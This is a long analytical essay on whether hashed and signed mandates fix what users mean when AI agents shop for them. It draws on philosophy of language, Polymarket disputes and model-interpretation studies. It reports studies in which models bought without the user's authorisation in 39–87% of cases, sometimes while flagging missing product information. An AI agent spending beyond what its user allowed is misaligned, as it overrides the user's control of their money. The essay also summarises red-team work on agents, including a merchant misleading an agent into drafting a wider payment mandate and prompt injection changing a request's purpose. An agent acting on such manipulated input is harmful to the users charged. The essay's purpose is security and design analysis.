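*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) presents a different design, for agents that write and publish software. Each mandate lists the agent's key, the services the agent may use, the actions it may take there, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date. A program that runs separately from the agent shows a plain-language version of the draft mandate on the user's computer or phone, and the user approves it with an ordinary passkey.

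When someone logs in to a website with a passkey, the site sends a random challenge, generated fresh for that login, and the passkey signs it together with some other data. Ganesan replaces the challenge with the hash of the mandate, so existing passkeys can sign mandates without modification. But the device that holds the passkey receives only the hash and can't show the user what it stands for, so the user depends entirely on the program that wrote the plain-language version of the mandate. If that program described permission to publish any package as permission to publish test versions, the passkey would produce a valid signature over the wider permission.

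Ganesan intends the screen to show exactly what the user is signing. For each high-risk action, such as publishing a package, the program sends a summary to the user's device, and the user's approval covers only that action. A summary of one action is easier to check than a general permission. But nobody has built the full system yet. Ganesan acknowledges that repeated requests can tire users and that only user studies can show whether they read the prompts carefully.

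### What the signature is for

Using a login key to approve mandates raises the older concern that people who log in with a key get used to signing random-looking data without reading it, and that data could be the hash of a contract. Wheeler (2004), in *dual-use digital signature vulnerability*, quotes one proposed safeguard, a tamper-resistant device that, like a notary, would show the signer the actual text, without invisible fonts, before allowing a signature. Passkeys reduce the risk because a passkey created for one site doesn't work on another, but this doesn't help if the misleading request comes from the site the signer normally logs in to.

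European signature formats let the signer state the purpose. ETSI, the European standards body that publishes them, defines an optional field called the **commitment type**. The signature covers this field along with the document, so nobody can change it afterwards. There are six standard values:

| Commitment type | What the signature indicates |
|---|---|
| Proof of origin | The signer created, approved and sent the content |
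| Proof of creation | The signer created it, but didn't necessarily approve or send it |
| Proof of approval | The signer approved the content |
| Proof of sender | The signer sent it, but didn't necessarily create it |
| Proof of receipt | The signer received the content |
| Proof of delivery | A service provider delivered it to a place where the recipient could get it |

Proof of approval is the most suitable value for the shoe mandate. Proof of origin would be inaccurate because it includes a claim that the signer created the content, and the agent wrote the sentence. With proof of receipt, the signer would only acknowledge that the agent had sent them a draft, which is the wrong kind of commitment for a merchant to rely on when charging the card.

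The field is useful when people disagree about whether a signature was an approval. It helps less if the software fills it in automatically, since a signer who never saw the words "proof of approval" can deny that purpose as easily as they can deny having seen the text. The field also records approval of the content without specifying what actions may follow. A manager can approve the wording of a purchase request and still expect someone else to decide whether to buy. And the field doesn't show which sense of "cool" the signer approved. Lopez Hernandez Ardieta, in a thesis on the reliability of digital signatures, notes that they serve in legal proceedings as evidence of the commitment a signatory made in the document. Here, a court would have a clear record of a commitment but would still have to work out its content.

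The agent protocols record purpose in other ways. AP2 has separate Checkout and Payment Mandates, which convey some of the same information as ETSI's field. It also requires a verifier to return a signed receipt containing a hash of the mandate and the result "success" or "error". "Success" means that the verifier accepted the mandate as sufficient authority for the purchase, not that the signer would like the shoes.

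Agent Authenticator attaches two flags to every signed action. One indicates that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other that a person approved this particular action. A later reader of the record can tell whether the user approved the specific action that day or only gave general permission weeks earlier. A payment network might reasonably treat these cases differently when a customer complains.

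### What the signer meant

A mandate can differ from what the signer wanted even if the owner of the key signed it, the screen was accurate and the purpose was clear. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could cause this mismatch, assuming that the cryptography works and nobody can forge a signature. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University and the financial software company Intuit, published this analysis of AP2 0.2 in August 2026.

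They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing records for disputes, and considered five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. They listed 48 threats and recorded who could carry out each one, where, with what access and for what purpose. To score a threat's severity, they averaged a conventional security rating with a rating for features specific to AI agents, such as acting autonomously, then multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks existed only as demonstrations. Misleading the agent before the user signs was rated 8.3 and 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2. Scores of 7.0 or more count as high, and eight threats reached that level in at least one arrangement.

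The list and the scores held up fairly well when others checked them. A separate automated analysis found 32 of the 48 threats and no new ones, and two outside reviewers concluded that the other 16 were valid and distinct. Eight experts scored a sample of 25 threats and matched the original severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement shows that the scoring is repeatable, but not how often such attacks would succeed against real shops. No complete public AP2 system existed, so the team had to attack one it had built.

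Aviv and colleagues class ten of the 48 threats as "Semantic Manipulation", in which the mandate has an effect the user didn't intend. Four of the ten corrupt the information or instructions the agent works from, and three interfere with the agent's tools or the way several agents combine their work. In the other three, which affect the mandate more directly, the agent fills in a missing limit without asking, the summary on the screen differs from the signed fields, or the screen receives one value and the verifier another. A hijacked approval screen, where the user agrees to a decoy while the device signs something else, belongs to a different group because it attributes the user's approval to a mandate they never saw.

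One of their demonstrations works without a false display. A user asks for a camera costing no more than 50 dollars. A dishonest merchant gives the agent misleading information, which leads it to draft a mandate with a maximum of 80 dollars and no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen shows the maximum and the missing restriction, with the explanation that both leave room for adjustments at checkout. The user accepts the explanation and signs. The merchant later charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and every check succeeds.

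This user saw the figure and approved it, so neither a better screen font nor a commitment type would have helped. The best evidence of what they meant, their original request for a camera at no more than 50 dollars, isn't in the mandate. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a transaction reflects the user's intent. They recommend that the trusted surface reject any maximum above the user's own limit, state clearly when there is no restriction on the payee, and sign only the bytes it has displayed. To enforce the 50-dollar limit, the surface has to get it from the user rather than the agent. This is practical for a number, which the user can type in, but harder for "cool", because the surface contains no AI and can't compare a user's taste with a list of products.

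The evidence of meaning therefore comes mostly from outside the signature. The blog Financial Cryptography (2008) made this argument about Ricardian contracts, which are written for both people and programs to read. It calls the signature on such a contract "just cryptographic sugar", because the issuer shows intent better by publishing the contract, announcing that it is for sale, and leaving other signed records of these events. For the shoes, the comparable records would be the user's conversation with the agent, any question the agent asked about colour, and perhaps the user's return of a tomato-red pair last spring. AP2 keeps the conversation from the merchant, so most of this evidence stays with the user and the agent's provider, who both have an interest in the outcome.

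More powerful cryptography has the same limitation. Gabbay proposes that agents attach to each action a mathematical proof that it satisfies a formally stated policy. A merchant could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work. But as Gabbay notes, the proof doesn't show that the policy is the right one. If the policy defines "red" as a range of colour codes, a valid proof can show that an item's colour is within that range even if the range is wrong.

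## Whether hashing a text fixes its meaning

If most evidence of what the signer meant lies outside the signature, it may seem odd that people hash instructions to preserve what a user wanted. The reasoning behind the practice, which people seldom write out, is short:

1. The hash fixes the words.
2. The words fix the meaning.
3. So the hash fixes the meaning.

Here, one thing fixes another if the second can't change while the first stays the same. The argument is valid under this definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

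The premise that a hash fixes the words is nearly true, because nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. This was not the case for an older function, SHA-1, once researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Switching to a stronger function such as SHA-256 solves that problem.

The premise that the words fix the meaning is harder to defend, although disagreement between readers doesn't by itself refute it. If two people add up the same bill and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake, and the bill still has a correct total. A counterexample would have to show that the same words mean different things on two occasions, or that two conflicting readings are both consistent with the words.

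"Cool red shoes" seems to have two readings, because "cool" can describe the shade of red or the style of the shoes. If the signer had one of them in mind, the phrase may have had a definite meaning all along, but the signer's intention fixed that meaning, and the hashed bytes don't include the intention.

### Whose size "my size" is

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives*, which circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1989, explains how one unambiguous sentence can have different meanings. Kaplan separates a word's **character** from its **content**. The character is the rule that competent speakers know. For "I", the rule is that it refers to whoever is speaking. The content is what the word contributes to what someone says on a particular occasion. Each works like a function:

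character: context → content

content: circumstances → the thing or value picked out

In Kaplan's example, he says today "I was insulted yesterday", and you say the same words tomorrow. Your claim is about a different person and a different day, even though you both understand the words correctly.

The phrase "my size" in the shoe mandate works the same way. If Ana and Ben each approve the nine-word description, the two texts have the same hash. But each has asked for shoes in their own size, so a pair that satisfies one request may violate the other. This counterexample to the premise that words fix meaning doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

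Kaplan's two functions also separate two mistakes an agent can make. It can get the content wrong by taking "my" to refer to the daughter whose shoes were in the last order. Or it can correctly look for Ana's size but find an outdated figure in her profile. The agent also drafted the sentence, which adds a complication. If "I" referred to whoever composed the words, the agent would be asking for shoes in its own size. The sentence makes sense only because Ana becomes its speaker by signing it, and any other agent that receives the text has to know this.

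Hashing the context along with the text works better for some words than for others. On Kaplan's account, what words like "I", "here" and "now" refer to depends on only a few facts about the context, mainly who is speaking, when and where. A mandate can handle "my" well by including the signer's key and the date, or by replacing "my size" with "European size 39". "Cool" is harder because someone would have to specify whose taste counts and how strict to be, and philosophers disagree about whether words of taste depend on context in Kaplan's way at all.

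### Cases that the words don't list

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a problem that more context can't solve. Kripke found the problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein held the view, so they often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

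*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All their past sums fit quus as well as plus, and if they meant quus, the right answer is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 correct. The person might say they learned to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask the same question about "count". They might point to their disposition to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows what someone will do, not what they ought to do.

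A sceptic could suggest that "red" in the shoe mandate applies to red shoes that shops listed before the signature and to blue ones listed afterwards, which would fit all the signer's past uses of the word. Nobody means anything so strange, but adding "by red I mean ordinary red" only gives the sceptic more words to misread. The same problem arises in less fanciful cases. A shop may start selling a white trainer that turns red through a phone app, and the mandate's nine words don't settle whether it counts.

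On Kripke's account, Wittgenstein answers the sceptic by appealing to shared practice. People learn "plus" and "red" through examples and correction, and others treat someone as meaning plus if that person's answers generally agree with theirs. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker object that Wittgenstein never accepted the sceptic's problem, because to understand a rule is already to know what counts as following it. For ordinary shopping, the two views have much the same practical result, since nearly everyone agrees that a bright red trainer is red.

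This reply is persuasive about most purchases, but it replaces the premise with the claim that words and a shared practice together fix the meaning, and the hashed bytes don't include that practice.

Kripke's example is arithmetic, so his problem applies equally to the 200-dollar limit and gives no special reason to distrust purpose text. The limit is more dependable than "cool" because people almost always agree about arithmetic and have built machines that follow the same practice, while people in one household may disagree about which shoes are cool. Experiments are needed to establish whether different language models share a practice.

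### The signer's own view of "cool"

A signer might be wrong about how their own words apply. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin imagines a parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind but expects the children to apply the instruction to situations nobody had thought of. A child might persuade the parent that something the parent had considered fair was unfair. Dworkin thinks the parent would say that the instruction had always covered this case, not that it had changed.

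On this view, the parent has told the children to follow the **concept** of fairness, not the parent's **conception** of it, which is the parent's current view of what is fair. Dworkin used this distinction to argue about broad clauses in the United States Constitution, such as the ban on cruel and unusual punishments.

In the shoe mandate, the same signed word, "cool", could mean what the signer finds cool when signing or what is cool, even if the signer doesn't appreciate it yet. Suppose the agent buys a square-toed pair that the signer dislikes at first but loves a month later, after friends admire it. The agent did what the signer asked, and perhaps did it well, if the signer meant what is cool, but if they meant their own taste at the time, the agent got it wrong and was lucky.

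One objection is that this gives too much power to whoever applies the text. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that the constitutional ban on cruel punishments refers to what people considered cruel when they adopted it. A shopper has a similar reason to prefer the narrower reading, because an agent with its own theory of coolness is hard to predict. Shoes also probably can't be cool independently of what anyone thinks of them.

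I think the objection succeeds for "cool" in most cases, but a signer can also use words like "fairly". Someone who asks for shoes from a company that treats its workers fairly probably wants the agent to reject a company that confiscates workers' passports, even if the signer had never considered that practice. We treat "cool" and "fairly" differently because of what we know about shopping and ethics, and a hash does not contain that knowledge.

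### Ricardian contracts

The strongest defence of hashing comes from the Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg and Gary Howland developed in the 1990s for an online bond-trading system. This defence doesn't depend on the premise that words fix meaning.

Every payment in such a system has to identify what is changing hands, and early digital money did this with numbers. Grigg recalls in *The Ricardian Contract* that DigiCash's first currency with real value was number 4, reportedly because test systems had already taken 0 to 3. A holder can learn very little from a number, and a bond may need terms for events such as a hostile takeover of the issuer or a large payout to shareholders. Grigg doubted that anyone could list all such events in advance, and expected the fields for them to fill up with legal text anyway.

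Grigg's solution was to build the system around the legal text. In the process described by Financial Cryptography (2016), the issuer writes an ordinary contract, tags the parties, amounts and dates so that programs can find them, and signs the document in a form that people can still read. A program then hashes the signed document, and the hash becomes its identifier. Payment records then give amounts in, for example, "972097bb..." instead of "GBP". Grigg's later retrospective, *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About*, explains that a prose contract turned out to be close to the "semantic essence" of a financial instrument.

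Grigg argues mainly that the hash prevents what he calls frog-boiling, where the stronger party to a contract changes the terms little by little. If an issuer edits a clause, the new document has a new hash, but the holders' signed payment records still contain the old one, so neither side can quietly substitute another version.

This narrows a later dispute. With a hash and a copy of the text, the parties can settle which version they agreed to and whether a clause was in it, so they can argue only about what the text means. The merchant can't claim that the shoe mandate asked for blue shoes, and the signer can't claim that it asked for boots. I think this defence succeeds. Hashing also makes disagreements about meaning easier to resolve, since everyone is interpreting the same sentence.

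Grigg wants the contract to be "the beginning and the end of the discussion", and expects that a hostile lawyer could only confirm the facts in it. But a court can accept every word as authentic and still have to decide whether a particular takeover was hostile. Grigg is more careful about computers, writing that a program with only the hash would be "entirely blind to the semantics of the instrument". He argues that users therefore need the contract itself, and that having the hash in their records supports a presumption that they have it. But users who have the contract can still disagree about what it means.

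### Hashing the user's instruction

Recent proposals apply a similar idea to AI agents. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) addresses chains of agents, where a person instructs one agent and it passes parts of the task to others. Prompt injection may change a request's purpose before it reaches an outside service, and the service cannot detect the change.

ACAP puts a SHA-256 hash of the user's original instruction in the first agent's credential, the signed record of what that agent may do. Each later credential contains the same hash. In Yakung's example, an inbox agent that may read and draft emails delegates to a summarising agent that may only read them. Anyone who has the user's original words can hash them and confirm that the summarising agent's credential descends from that instruction. The program hashes the raw bytes without first converting them to a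 canonical form.

Yakung calls this "intent binding", though the term implies more than a hash can provide. Suppose Ana's agent passes the shoe errand to a second agent as "find stylish trainers, any colour". The second agent's credential still contains the hash of Ana's original words, even though the agent is working from different ones. The hash shows where the task came from, but not whether the new wording is faithful to the original. Separate rules limit the second agent, which can't have wider permissions than the first or keep them longer. Those rules would stop the summarising agent from drafting an email, regardless of what either agent thought the user meant.

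HARP Protocol's *HARP-PROMPT Specification* protects a different step, the delivery of a prompt to the agent. A separate program hashes the prompt and must verify the hash before handing the prompt over, so that the agent receives exactly the text that someone reviewed. This would catch the change from "cool red shoes" to "stylish trainers" if it happened during delivery.

Besides the words of the prompt, HARP's hash covers the time of creation, the target and any session identifier. This partly follows Kaplan's remedy of recording the context. However, the agent's memory is outside the specification's scope, so two agents could receive the same prompt with the same hash when only one of them remembers that Ana finds trainers ugly.

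### The suit market

Large sums of money have depended on hashed prose at Polymarket, an online prediction market. Its users buy Yes or No shares in questions about future events. A winning share pays one dollar and a losing share pays nothing.

Polymarket's design is much like Grigg's. A separate system called UMA settles disputes about the questions, and according to UMA, the data it receives includes the full text of the question. Polymarket's *Conditional Token Framework* describes how software hashes this data to get the question's ID, then derives the identifiers of the Yes and No shares from that ID, so changing one letter of the question would produce different shares.

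In February 2025, a reporter at the White House asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, why he wasn't wearing a suit. He said he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word he used, *kostium*, can also refer to a uniform or another coordinated outfit. Polymarket then opened markets on when he would wear a suit. The largest, quoted in Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, would resolve to Yes if he "is photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. A consensus of credible reporting would decide whether he had.

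On 24 June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that appeared to be the same fabric, though with a less traditional cut than a Western suit. The BBC called it a black suit, and one of Polymarket's own social media accounts posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night".

Anyone can propose an answer to a Polymarket question by putting down a deposit, typically 750 dollars, and anyone can challenge it by matching the deposit. Polymarket's *Resolution* explains that a second challenge sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's tokens. Votes count in proportion to the tokens that each voter has committed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results for the suit market:

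| Date of dispute | "No suit yet" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | – |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% |

The market closed on 8 July with the answer No, after about 242 million dollars of trading.

The text and its hash stayed the same throughout. Polymarket Guide's *Argument Summary* records two main disagreements, both about interpretation. One was whether the press had reached a consensus. Politico called the outfit a black suit, the New York Times mentioned a "suit jacket", Reuters wrote of "suit-style jackets", and the Associated Press didn't mention his clothes. Polymarket's rule for deciding what counted as a suit used the words "credible" and "consensus", so people then had to decide what those words covered. This is the regress that Kripke describes, where a rule for applying a word contains more words to apply.

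The other disagreement was about precedent. Zelensky had worn the same outfit in Berlin in May, and voters hadn't accepted it as a suit. Some Yes traders argued that the answer should change because reporters were now calling it one. The guide rejects this argument because the change in reporting was neither clear nor consistent. The guide plainly favours the No side, so its ranking of news outlets deserves some caution.

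Polymarket never defined "suit" in the question. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, traders had mostly agreed in earlier discussions and disputes that it meant a Western-style suit. A newcomer could have checked the hash and read every word of the question without learning this. Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the final period, so more experienced traders apparently did know and found the result fairly predictable.

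The 93% vote also doesn't prove that the outfit wasn't a suit. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a vote is final, the system treats the winning answer as correct. Their main example is a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. No qualifying agreement existed, yet the market settled as Yes. The wording was reasonably clear, but fixing it didn't ensure that voters followed it. Liu and colleagues propose a second review that could overrule voters and take their deposits. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims that anyone had manipulated the suit vote.

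Such disputes are rare. Wen, Zhou and Huang found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, or about four in a thousand (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026). This supports the view that shared practice settles most cases, although some doubtful answers probably go unchallenged because challengers risk losing a deposit.

Wen and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the disputed events from the rules and dates alone. In a test set where half the events were disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events rather than from visibly unclear wording. The models may simply have been poor at noticing unclear wording, but the suit market fits the explanation, because the word "suit" seems clear until somebody wears a jacket that is almost a suit.

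Models that could search the web did much better once a dispute had begun, and the best matched the final result in 232 of 259 markets. Many of these cases may have been easy, since Liu and colleagues found in their own data that more than half of challenges involved answers proposed too early. Agreement with the voters also shows only that a model can predict their decision, which may be wrong.

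### Invasion, permanence and a late confirmation

Defining a term in the text doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of dispute. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela, with more than $10.5 million at stake, according to Quartz. Under its rules, the market would resolve to "Yes" only if the US began "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket announced that the raid didn't qualify, even though President Trump had said that the US would "run" the country.

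The rules defined "invade", so one trader's complaint that "words are redefined at will" was unfair in that respect. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* reproduces the rules and shows the markets for January and March 2026 as resolved, with Yes at zero. But traders then argued about "intended to establish control" instead of "invade", and had to decide whose intention counted and whether a president's remark was evidence of it. Similarly, a signer who defined "cool" as "in this season's fashion magazines" would narrow the question but still leave open which magazines count.

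A larger dispute followed in June, over a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that the decision rested with anonymous token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. With so few people deciding, it may be an exaggeration to say that "shared practice" settles the contract's meaning.

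Polymarket's rules also let it add clarifications to a question after trading has begun, as long as they don't change the question's "fundamental intent". It publishes them on the blockchain, and voters should consider them. The original text keeps its hash, so this isn't frog-boiling in Grigg's sense. But a clarification that changes how voters read the original text can affect a trader much as an edit would.

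Traders dispute how Polymarket settled a market on whether the company Strategy would "sell any Bitcoin" by 31 May 2026. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the company later disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The market page included a clarification, quoted by AMBCrypto, that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify". Two traders allege that Polymarket wrongly settled the market as No. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports that they filed their complaint in a New York state court on 3 July. Their claims include breach of contract. A hash can help show which words were in the original question, but not whether a promise to pay if a company sells bitcoin by a certain date also requires the company to announce the sale by then.

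## How models and context change the reading of the same words

Polymarket's traders could watch each other argue about what counted as a "suit", but an agent with the shoe mandate decides alone what "cool red shoes" covers. The signer may never learn that another agent would have decided differently. If shared practice helps fix what words mean, it matters whether different language models have a shared practice for interpreting them.

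Researchers have tested this by keeping a text the same and changing the model, the wording of the question, or the surrounding information, or by repeating the test unchanged. Most of their experiments record what a model did, such as which product it bought. That is weak evidence of how the model read the text, because a reading is a set of permitted actions and a purchase is only one of them.

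### A different reading or a different choice

Suppose two agents receive Ana's shoe mandate and the same shop's catalogue. Agent A buys crimson trainers and agent B buys tomato-red loafers. If both took "cool" to mean stylish and would have accepted either pair, they agree about the words and made different choices. Ana left that choice to her agent, so she has little reason to complain. But if A took "cool" to mean a bluish shade, it would reject the loafers, and on A's reading, B bought something Ana didn't ask for.

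To tell these cases apart, one can ask each agent, separately for each pair in the catalogue, whether buying it would comply with the instruction. Let *a* and *b* be the pairs the agents bought, and *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ the sets of pairs they accept. The choices differ if *a* ≠ *b* and the readings differ if *R*ₐ ≠ *R*ᵦ, and either can happen without the other.

| Purchases | Answers about the catalogue | Conclusion |
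|---|---|---|
| Different | The agents accept exactly the same pairs, including both purchases | Same reading, different choices |
| Different | A rejects the pair that B bought | Different readings |
| Same | A accepts a burgundy pair that B rejects | Different readings that the purchases don't reveal |
| Same or different | An agent rejects the pair it bought itself | The agent may have acted outside its own reading |

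The comparison is only fair if both agents have the same facts. If one has Ana's size and the other has her daughter's, they will accept different shoes even though they interpret "my size" the same way. Each agent also needs to answer each question several times, with varied wording and the products in a different order, because a single agent's answers can vary. If A gives a different answer about the burgundy pair in three attempts out of ten, a single disagreement with B proves very little.

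### Different models and new versions

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment similar to the shoe errand, but with an even vaguer instruction. Researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps. They told each model that the user had no particular requirements and asked it to buy something that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the products' positions between trials. The models often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely.

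During the project, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers repeated some of the trials with the same instruction and catalogue. The office lamp chosen most often changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the toilet paper chosen most often changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa's share of purchases in its category fell by about 25 percentage points.

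The choices of two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, showed no statistically significant change between early August and late September 2025. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that models differ in what they buy and in how a product's position affects them.

These are probably differences in choice. The user had no requirements, so every toothpaste on the page was allowed, and a model could switch brands without reading the instruction any differently. The switch matters a great deal to the sellers, but it matters to the signer only if the two products differ in a way the signer cares about.

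Unstated requirements bear more directly on how a model reads an instruction. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each of their main prompts stated ten of a task's requirements, and they checked whether the output also satisfied the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting conventions, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

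The shoe mandate has both kinds of gap. Most models will probably follow the ordinary convention of buying one pair instead of three. A model is more likely to miss the situation-specific requirement to check the size when the last order was a present.

Yang and colleagues then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A small update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when there were 19.

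The study used models that are now old and prompts that the researchers assembled artificially, so its percentages may not apply to current agents. The underlying problem probably still applies, because people can only test a new version against requirements that somebody has thought of. The study also measures outputs, which don't show whether a model that omits a weather warning didn't read the instruction as requiring one or recognised the requirement and failed to meet it.

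A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers' cues influence AI shoppers, used the names "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-mini", which can refer to different versions over time. To avoid distorting comparisons, the experimenters collected all the GPT-4o data for each product category in a single day. If a mandate stays open for a month, the model interpreting it could change during that time unless the mandate names an exact version.

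### How much permission the words give

Models also differ in how much they take an instruction to permit. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models the same delegated shopping task. According to the prompt, the user didn't want to be interrupted unless necessary. A card described the product, the user's past concerns, the price limit, the return policy and the stock. The researchers changed one feature at a time, for example by removing fit information for a shopper who had complained about fit before.

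Fifteen people played the shopper and marked the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. When a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought anyway 39% of the time, GPT-5.5 51%, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B both 87%.

These differences look more like differences in reading, since the models disagree about what the user has allowed. In 60% of the purchases where product information was missing or contradictory, the model flagged the problem in the same response, so oversight doesn't explain those purchases. Either those models read the instruction as permitting purchases on weak evidence, or they acted against their own reading. The researchers would have needed to ask the models directly to find out which.

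The models agreed almost completely about the price limit. When an otherwise suitable product was priced 20% above the user's stated maximum, they bought it in only 0.4% of cases. When the price was below the maximum, they bought it in 91% to 99% of cases under the more permissive instructions. Even the models that bought most freely stopped at the limit. In Kripke's terms, the sixteen models share a practice for "no more than 200 dollars", but don't seem to share one for "don't interrupt me unless necessary".

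People don't fully agree on when to allow an automatic purchase either. Agreement among the fifteen participants was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even in the most favourable case, when the product was well matched, returnable and normally priced, 37 of 63 answers withheld permission to buy it automatically. Shimizu and colleagues could predict much of where a person drew the line from that person's other answers, so the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. But the purchases were invented and nobody's money was at stake, so participants might draw the line elsewhere when spending their own.

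In a study of exam marking, by contrast, the models agreed more than the people did. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules were explicit, all 29 largely agreed. The rules did not specify how to mark an answer that lacked the decisive legal citation, and the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the minority's.

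This experiment comes closer to measuring readings directly, since a mark depends on how the marker understands the rule. Fifteen answers are a small sample, but they suggest that different models can share a practice even where the text has a gap. A shared practice would make a purchase more predictable, but not necessarily what the signer wanted. A signer whose sense of "cool" matches the third examiner's position would get the same unwanted shoes from nearly every agent, so comparing several models wouldn't reveal the problem.

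### The wording of the question

When a verifier asks a model to interpret a mandate, the wording of the question can affect the answer. The best evidence comes from law, where some judges and scholars have proposed asking models what ordinary people understand by a disputed term.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked each of 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, using nine versions of the question for each dispute. In one illustration, a contractor insured for "landscaping" work installs a trampoline in a family's garden. A child is later injured on it, and the question is whether the insurance covers the claim. Some versions only reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or swapped options A and B. Others asked whether the contractor was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement.

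This produced 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. In 2,061 of them, the model gave each verdict at least once across the nine wordings.

The figure overstates how unstable the models were, because one differing verdict in nine counts as inconsistency. GPT-4 gave the same verdict to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which is confusing for people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases.

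The simplest wording, which asked whether the person was covered, yes or no, was also the most stable. With that question, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view of participants 83% of the time, after the researchers chose the best threshold for its scores. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, and the bath cracks and damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of participants did.

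According to Purushothama and colleagues, earlier work by Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five legal scenarios and found that models' answers depended considerably on the wording, whichever model or training method he examined. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

Most of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested were fairly small, and they deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, so their results are weaker evidence about current shopping agents. Shimizu and colleagues' newer experiment found milder effects. They wrote 24 paraphrases of the shopping instruction and ranked the models by how often each bought on weak evidence. The rankings agreed well with the original one, with a median correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same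 order. Irrelevant edits, such as reordering clauses, changed the rate of purchases much less than giving the agent more freedom did. However, individual decisions can change even when the ranking is stable, and a signer cares about the decision on their own purchase.

In the shoe example, a merchant could word its program's question as "Do these shoes fit the request?" or "Is there any reason to think these shoes don't fit the request?" Both wordings should lead to the same decision. If they don't, the merchant has a financial reason to choose the one that leads to a sale. Purushothama and colleagues use the term "prompt shopping" for rewording a question until it produces the desired answer.

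Small additions to the request can also legitimately change the answer. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) tested models on about 6,100 queries, each with five products to choose from. The models first had to pick the best product in general, then the best one for the user. For cars, GPT-5 chose the study's reference product in 5.0% of queries under the general instruction and in 59.4% under the personal one. For software questions, the figures were 1.8% and 96.7%. "Cool red shoes" doesn't specify whether the shoes should be cool in general or cool for Ana, and a model may buy something quite different depending on which phrase it fills in.

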